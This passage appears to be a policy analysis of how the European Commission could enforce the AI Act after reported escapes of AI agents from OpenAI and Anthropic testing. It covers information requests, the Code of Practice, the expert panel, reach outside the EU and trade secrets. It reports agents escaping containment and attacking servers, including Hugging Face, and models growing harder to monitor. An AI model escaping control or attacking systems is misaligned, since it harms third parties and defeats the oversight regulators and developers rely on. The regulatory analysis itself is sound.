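On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their escaped agents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO, 2026, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*).

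The replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. That was 18 days after the questions and four months after OpenAI announced the break-in. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. That was still the case on December 6, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). There is no public sign of a qualified alert, a compulsory evaluation, a withdrawal or a fine under these powers.

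Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on September 11 that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that officials could recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the escaped agents, because it applies to models on the market and these were still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during a test but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, the Commission could act on the attack on Hugging Face but probably not on the alarm two weeks earlier, when stopping the test would have done the most good. Bloomberg's sources describe a broader argument, that the escapes show a failure to assess risk during internal research.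 KultureGeek notes that Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks from their development. If courts accept that argument, the Commission could ask about a test before anything escapes.

### Documents the AI Office should already have

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is meant to give the AI Office much of the background before an emergency. Under its safety and security chapter, developers give the office their framework for managing severe risks and send a report on each new model by the time it goes on sale. The report covers what the model can do, which tests the developer and outsiders ran, and what safeguards are in place. Developers generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

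An official who had read such a report could skip the most basic questions and ask what had changed since. But the Code lets a developer acting in good faith send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US order arrived, so the AI Office might have had only the interim version. Even the full report is the developer's own account, and it can't show who has used the model since the report was written.

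A developer that hasn't signed the Code still has the same legal duties. Mätzler says it can meet them another way, and the Commission can demand its documents under Article 91. Meta, for example, said in July 2025 that it would not sign. But officials might have to work out during an emergency how such a company assesses risk and whether its method is adequate. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which gives developers a financial reason to sign.

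Some information can reach the AI Office without going through the developer's management. The Commission's whistleblower tool lets staff and contractors answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on another company's model have a separate complaints channel. The general complaints tool excludes breaches of the rules for general-purpose models, so if an AI agent attacked a company's servers, that company would have no dedicated channel unless it also built on the agent's underlying model. It could still contact the office directly, but staff there would have to recognise that the message was urgent.

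### Who would do the testing

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission's website, but they also worked on research funding and innovation policy. The office can draw on the scientific panel for technical judgement. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the Commission had appointed the panel by June 2026. The panel's members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* identifies Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the office's lead scientific adviser.

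The panel's members are well qualified to advise, but they are not a standing team of testers. Under the panel's rules, the Commission pays members for tasks that the AI Office requests, so writing an alert on their own initiative is apparently unpaid. Members are subject to fairly strict independence rules, and when the Commission appoints outside evaluators, it must also consider any contracts they have had with developers in the previous 12 months. METR, which studied the July intrusion, would face questions about its later agreement with Anthropic, although an emergency evaluation would need its experience. The Commission can keep a list of approved experts and appoint panel members directly, which should at least save time on recruitment.

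In an open letter that Uuk describes, three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself. The Commission had already partly addressed this in September, when it said it was building secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on developers' statements alone, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It did not say which models it would test there. Until the environments are ready, the Commission's right to inspect weights will be hard to use in an emergency, because storing and running a copy of a frontier model while protecting it from theft takes preparation.

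### Developers outside the Union

The Act covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers outside the Union generally have to appoint a representative inside it, so the Commission has someone to send requests to. A withdrawal would apply only to the EU market, so Anthropic or OpenAI could keep running the model in the United States and using it internally. An agent that escaped there could still attack a server in Paris.

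As with other shutdowns, officials could easily check that the public service had stopped, but they would need the developer's records to find out whether it still served European customers by another route. Articles 90 to 94 do not explicitly give officials the right to enter a company's premises, though an evaluation can include access to the servers that host the model.

American law could restrict that access. If the US government repeated its June ban on foreign users, Anthropic would need an export licence before it could give most European testers access. It might then have to choose between a European fine and American criminal penalties. Bloomberg also notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against US companies, so a recall could quickly become a trade dispute.

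### Trade secrets and the right to be heard

Developers have good reason to worry about handing over their weights and source code. The Commission's outside experts must keep this material confidential and have proper security, and the AI Office can withhold documents from the panel if it sees a security risk. These protections make a leak less likely, but each extra copy of the weights must also be secured.

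In a case that could end in a fine, the developer can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents mentioned in those findings, with other companies' business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the full versions, but the developer's own employees can't. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document from the outside advisers too.

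If the Commission had issued an urgent order like the one in June, Anthropic would have been entitled to the "exact grounds" in writing, which is more than it says it got from the Commerce Department. It would not have had an immediate right to the file. If Amazon had treated its jailbreak report as confidential, the engineers who had to retrain the classifier would have seen only a redacted copy. The Commission can overrule a confidentiality claim, but it must first give the owner a week to object and, if the owner objects, wait at least another week before disclosure. Amazon could have avoided the delay by agreeing to show Anthropic the report.
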